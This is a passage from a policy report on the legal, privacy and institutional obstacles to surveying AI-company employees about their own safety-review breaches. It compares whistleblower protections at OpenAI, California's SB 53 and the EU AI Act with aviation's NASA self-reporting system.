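Homewood and colleagues point out that an employee who describes a breach to an outsider might violate a confidentiality agreement. Even an internal admission may be passed on. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) quotes the National Whistleblower Center's warning that company lawyers must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's. Likewise, if an employee tells a company lawyer that she skipped a review and her interests later diverge from the company's, the lawyer represents the company.

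AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. It suggests that raising a concern internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure alone doesn't show this, because most whistleblowers may start by telling somebody at work. If 95% did, they would account for about 95% of retaliation cases even if reporting internally were no riskier than going to a regulator.

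AIWI makes a stronger point by citing the Digital Realty case, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who told only her employer would have no claim under that law.

### Small specialist teams

All these costs depend on somebody working out who made the admission. In a specialist team that can be easy, even if the survey collects no names. Suppose a company with 200 technical staff asks respondents for their team (six options) and their length of service, job level and office (four options each). That makes 384 possible combinations of answers. If staff were spread over them at random, about 60% would be the only person with their combination.

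Publishing only totals helps hide who admitted a breach, but readers can sometimes work it out by subtracting one total from another. If a report lists three admissions among the 40 people in research, and two among the 39 who are permanent staff, the one contractor must have made the third. Managers can also narrow the search with information from outside the survey, such as system logs showing who ran models with tool access last quarter.

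To protect staff, a surveyor can ask fewer background questions and combine small groups before reporting results, but employees may not notice. At the clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh, leaving out questions about workers' teams had no clear effect on what the workers reported. The surveyor may have to tell staff which details it has left out and why that protects them.

### What whistleblowing policies and laws protect

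In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, they complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect reports of lawbreaking, didn't cover the risks they feared because those weren't yet illegal. Companies and lawmakers have since partly addressed these complaints.

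In January, OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy that prohibits retaliation against employees who raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policies. Staff can report concerns to an anonymous hotline, introduced in 2024, or to government agencies. AIWI, which had assessed the earlier version, found that the new one fully or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. Violations of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety framework, now have their own reporting route. The company promises to acknowledge reports within two business days and to check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases.

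Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised OpenAI's earlier channels for running through the legal team that would also defend the company. The revised policy gives the central role to the compliance team, but AIWI finds it unclear how independent that team is. AIWI also doubts that employees could enforce the policy's promise not to retaliate where the law doesn't already protect them, since most US technology companies can dismiss staff without giving a reason.

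Anthropic has published a policy for reporting failures to follow its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI says that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026. AIWI had asked companies to publish them, and The Information reports that one company, which it does not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

Two laws now add protection for staff at AI developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks from retaliation if they report certain dangers or violations of the act. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of that act.

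Both laws protect people from punishment for making a report, but not for the conduct they report. If an engineer tells her manager that she ran a model before the required review, the company may be unable to punish her for telling, but it can still discipline her for running the model. Ticking "yes" in an anonymous survey may not count as a protected report, especially if the survey comes from an outside researcher with no authority to investigate.

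Company policies seem to have the same limit. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention leniency for people who report themselves, and neither does AIWI's assessment of the policy. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 questionnaire had 16 questions about whistleblowing, on matters such as anonymity, retaliation and who may investigate, but none about what happens to an employee who reports her own breach. Several companies said they protect people who report in good faith, but "good faith" means that the person reporting may be wrong about a violation, not that she may have committed it.

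Admitting a breach can weaken an employee's position. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. They point out that it is very hard to prove such a dismissal was retaliation. An employee who had admitted breaking a safety rule would find it harder still, because she would have given the company a legitimate reason to dismiss her.

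### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

AIWI has run a survey open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. Coventry University's ethics board approved the questions. The core survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. AIWI asks what concerns people are aware of, what stops them from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and which channels exist for disclosing them. The listed topics don't include respondents' own breaches, so the survey can't produce an admission rate, but it could show which of the consequences in this section staff worry about most.

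The survey's design removes some reasons to hide the truth. Every question is optional, including the one that asks for the employer's name. AIWI tells respondents that it won't compare or rank companies, so they gain nothing by making their employer look better or worse. It also advises them to use a personal device on a private network.

But an anonymous survey that anyone can open has to keep out impostors. AIWI says it will recruit through channels that give some indication of where respondents work, and include trivial questions that only insiders could answer. It also says it will remove contradictory responses and monitor "metadata on survey completion" for suspicious behaviour, although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same page.

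AIWI may mean only that it collects nothing that identifies a person. The time someone takes to finish a questionnaire would rarely identify them. But the people AIWI wants to reassure build software, and some will notice the contradiction. The safer course would be to list exactly what the system records, who can see it and when AIWI deletes it.

AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results seem to have appeared by late October 2026. The results may understate the barriers, because the people most afraid to speak up are the least likely to answer a survey about it.

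### Pilots who report their own errors

US commercial pilots have a protection for admitting errors that staff at AI developers lack. Since 1976 they have been able to report errors, including their own, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA's rules bar it from using them as evidence in enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

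If the pilot files a report within ten days, the FAA won't normally fine her or suspend her licence, even if it learns of the violation in another way. It may still put the violation on record. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and she hadn't committed another in the previous five years. Pilots and other aviation staff have filed well over a million reports, which have helped to uncover hazards such as confusing procedures.

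The system can't show how common an error is, because people choose whether to report. To measure how often safety events happened, NASA set up the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), a confidential telephone survey that interviewed more than 20,000 pilots in the early 2000s. Interviewers asked how often events such as bird strikes and near-collisions had happened on recent flights. Most of these events didn't involve the pilot breaking a rule, so the survey would have been easier to answer honestly than one about skipped safety reviews.

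An AI developer could copy the survey more easily than the protection that aviation gives pilots who admit breaches. Its staff have no equivalent of NASA, which collects admissions but can't punish anyone for them, and no regulator has promised to waive their penalties. Such a promise would address only part of their fear, because they mainly have their employer to fear, and even the FAA's leniency doesn't bind the airline that employs the pilot.

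The employer could make its own version of the promise by agreeing never to use survey answers in disciplinary proceedings, while remaining free to act on logs and other evidence. This would be easier to defend than an amnesty, because it would not excuse the breach. A waiver limited to inadvertent violations, like the one for pilots, would help the engineer who thought that "looks fine" meant a completed review, but not the one who knew the review was unfinished and ran the model anyway.

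### Why a company may prefer not to ask

In 2007 NASA refused a journalist's request for data from its NAOMS survey, saying that releasing them could damage public confidence in airlines and hurt their business. NASA published an edited version after Congress objected. The National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, later advised against using the published data to measure trends, partly because the survey was flawed.

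An AI developer would be asking about its own conduct, so it has more to lose. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review showing that a company knew of potential harms and didn't respond properly may help to establish negligence in court. SB 53 adds a more direct risk because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and allows fines when they don't. If a developer's framework requires a review before a model gets tool access, a survey in which 12% of staff admit skipping that review could become evidence against the company.

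Regulators and journalists already scrutinise AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission has opened a broad investigation of the AI industry, according to The Straits Times, and a company under investigation may have to keep records it would otherwise delete. Staff could also leak the survey results. A headline that one engineer in eight skips safety reviews would damage the company even if most of those reviews were finished an hour later.

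A company can reduce these risks by having a law firm run the survey. Homewood and colleagues note that in many jurisdictions, legal privilege can then protect sensitive communications and findings. But the arrangement protects the company rather than its staff, and employees who know that the lawyers represent the company may admit less. Randomised response would leave no individual confessions for a court to obtain, though the court could still seek the estimated breach rate.

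These reasons for silence are weaker than they first appear. The negligence risk that Homewood and colleagues describe comes from knowing about a problem and failing to respond. If a company finds that 12% of staff skip reviews, hires more reviewers and repeats the survey six months later, it has a record of responding. It may also catch a dangerous habit before the habit causes an accident, and an accident would expose the company to far worse publicity and lawsuits than a survey would.

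However, a company that doesn't expect to fix what it finds is safer not knowing, and an executive worried about next quarter's launch may think so too. Regulators could change this by promising not to use honest survey results as evidence for penalties, as the FAA does with pilots' reports. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act includes such a promise.
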